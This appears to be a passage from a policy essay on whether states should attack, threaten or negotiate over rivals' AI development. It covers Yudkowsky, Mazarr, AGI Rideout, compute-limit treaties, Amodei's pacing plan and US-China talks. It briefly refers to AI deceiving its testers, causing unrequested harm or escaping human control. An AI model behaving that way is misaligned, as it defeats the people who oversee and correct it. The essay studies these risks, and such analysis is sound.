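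Some advocates of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models, because researchers learn more by studying powerful AI than weak AI, and powerful AI can do some of the research itself. If so, stopping AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many dangers also need laws, treaties and new institutions, which faster computers can't speed up very much.

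Both arguments apply to a voluntary slowdown, during which researchers still have their chips and models. An attack destroys chips that researchers could have used to test models and look for signs of deception. The victim would probably use its remaining chips for whatever would restore its position fastest, and safety research might come last.

The time gained would also be of limited use if the attacker kept racing. An American attack on China would slow the country in second place but leave the leading AI projects running. Aschenbrenner has argued that a large lead would let the United States use some of that time for safety. That is possible, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would do so, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

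Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An attack on China could make an American pause last longer. But Scher and colleagues also estimated that if both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt on other countries, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

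A country that secretly resumed AI development after an attack could run a more dangerous project than the one it lost. Iraq hid its nuclear program after Israel bombed Osirak, and China might similarly move its best researchers to military sites, where outside experts would have less chance to find mistakes. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust American warnings about safety, or to believe that the United States was not preparing another attack.

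Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe falls from 20 percent to 10 percent if both countries use the delay for safety, but rises to 25 percent if the attacked country resumes in secret. The average falls to the 15 percent used in the first row if there is a two-thirds chance that both use the delay for safety. If that chance is only one-third, the average is 20 percent, the same as without an attack. Below one-third, the attack makes an AI catastrophe more likely even if it never leads to a war.

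The reason for attacking affects these odds. In *Infinite Potential*, the RAND game about a Chinese AGI program, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to act against China's AI. If real officials reasoned the same way, the ones most willing to attack might be the least interested in using the delay for safety. An attack by people who feared all superintelligence, and had stopped their own country's work on it, would be more likely to lower the risk.

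Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that to benefit from AI, people need a way of living with it that leaves them meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build that way of life. An attack on a rival's AI development might gain time to build it while damaging the stability needed to do so.

### Who would accept which risk

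Yudkowsky is willing to risk nuclear war because he thinks governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, as he wrote in a 2023 *Time* article excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. But he does not think that attacking a few AI projects would save anyone.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the people, because other researchers would carry on and everyone would die slightly later. The argument is directed at individuals who might attack AI companies, but it also applies to an isolated strike by a state. If the strike leaves r′ almost equal to r, it gains almost nothing.

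He would reserve force for protecting a worldwide ban that was already working. He gives the example of North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, building a data center with stolen chips. He doubts that North Korea would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for it. He wants any warning to be blunt because wars have started when leaders failed to predict that another country would use force.

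Suppose the ban keeps the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, and its collapse would raise that to 95 percent. If a nuclear war would be as bad as the catastrophe, a strike certain to save the ban would be the lesser risk if its chance of starting such a war was below about 94 percent. If the ban's collapse would raise the chance of catastrophe only to 20 percent, the limit would be about 11 percent. Most of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is therefore about how dangerous AI is and whether a ban could work, since someone who agreed with him on both could reasonably accept a large risk of war.

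Hendrycks and colleagues favor the threat of sabotage and hope that nobody has to carry out its most violent forms. A threat can be worth making even when an attack is not. Take the first row of the table and suppose that an attack has a 10 percent chance of leading to a general war. The attack's expected harm is 23.5 points, compared with 20 for the race. Suppose also that a threat has a 50 percent chance of persuading both countries to slow down, which lowers the risk from the race to 10 percent. A government that makes the threat, and attacks if it fails, faces an expected harm of about 17 points. In this example, the threat is better than the race if it works more than about 26 percent of the time.

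However, once the threat has failed, the government would do better to back down, because 23.5 is more than 20. A rival that knew this would have less reason to give in. The threat may still work if the rival is unsure how the government judges the odds, or fears that the government's leaders would attack out of anger or pride. But the same uncertainty could lead to an attack that the government would have judged too risky when calmer.

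In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects both attacking a rival's AI development and threatening to attack it. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to be much better in some fields than in others. No single breakthrough would then give one country complete dominance, so there would be no moment when an attack could prevent it.

Mazarr thinks the more likely danger is a growing number of separate emergencies. A terrorist might use AI to design a disease, criminals might use it to attack critical infrastructure, or an AI might cause harm nobody asked for. Bombing another country's data centers would do little about most of these. He admits his view could change if a single major threshold appeared that made a country fear strategic defeat. AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which makes rapid progress more plausible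 than if people had to do every step themselves.

### Making an attack less useful

An attack has to be better than other options, such as negotiation, as well as the race. Suppose negotiations have a 25 percent chance of lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 percent to 5 percent, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Trying them first would lower the expected risk to about 16 percent. If the attack would ruin the chance of a deal, the limit on s in the first row falls from 6 percent to about 1.5 percent.

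In *AGI Rideout*, Frelinger and Mueller model their proposals on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. They want the United States to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could withstand its rival's new weapons would have less reason to bomb the laboratories that might design them.

Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It therefore addresses the danger of war and reduces the harm from being overtaken, but does little directly about the risk of losing control of AI.

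Mazarr calls his combination of mutual promises, continued investment and protected infrastructure "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States would also show restraint in using new abilities from AI, and its intelligence agencies would watch for misuse, rapid progress by rivals and signs that an AI was out of control. Society would prepare for attacks and accidents by improving cybersecurity and planning for disaster recovery.

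This approach does more than *AGI Rideout* to reassure the rival, and it puts more emphasis on accidents. But the investment could worry China despite the reassuring promise. If each country invests enough to be sure of keeping up, the result may look much like a race.

The promise would also have to be believable. Patell and Guest suggest "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival state even after gaining an overwhelming lead. As a precedent for restraint, they note that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

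A country can sometimes help a rival while giving up very little. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to the alignment problem in the same way, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This could lower r without giving anyone a reason to attack. But some methods for controlling AI may also make it more useful, and governments would hesitate to share those.

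### Negotiated pacing

An agreement to slow down would address the danger of losing control more directly. Philip Root's RAND game models, which predicted mutual sabotage, also suggest why rivals might accept one. When he adds dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI, cooperation becomes possible.

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how strict a full halt would be. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring by authorities. DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train R1. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a monitored site.

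Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead. It could also expose secrets to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. Some contributors to the Perry World House collection doubt that traditional arms control suits AGI, and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

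Amodei proposes something much milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). American law would require leading companies to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let big companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

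Three such waits would add six to nine months, far less time than the most destructive attacks in the strike model might gain. But researchers would still have their chips and could use the whole delay to study the new model. The waits would also give China no reason to retaliate. However, if China did not slow down too, three waits could use up the lead, which Scher and colleagues estimated at around six months. American companies would then press the government to drop the rule.

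After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he did not describe any. China's account said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

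US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. Neither government has announced a limit on training or a system of inspections, so the talks have probably done little so far to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. The incident channel could lower the risk of war sooner, because an official who saw signs of sabotage could ask the other government about it before recommending a response.
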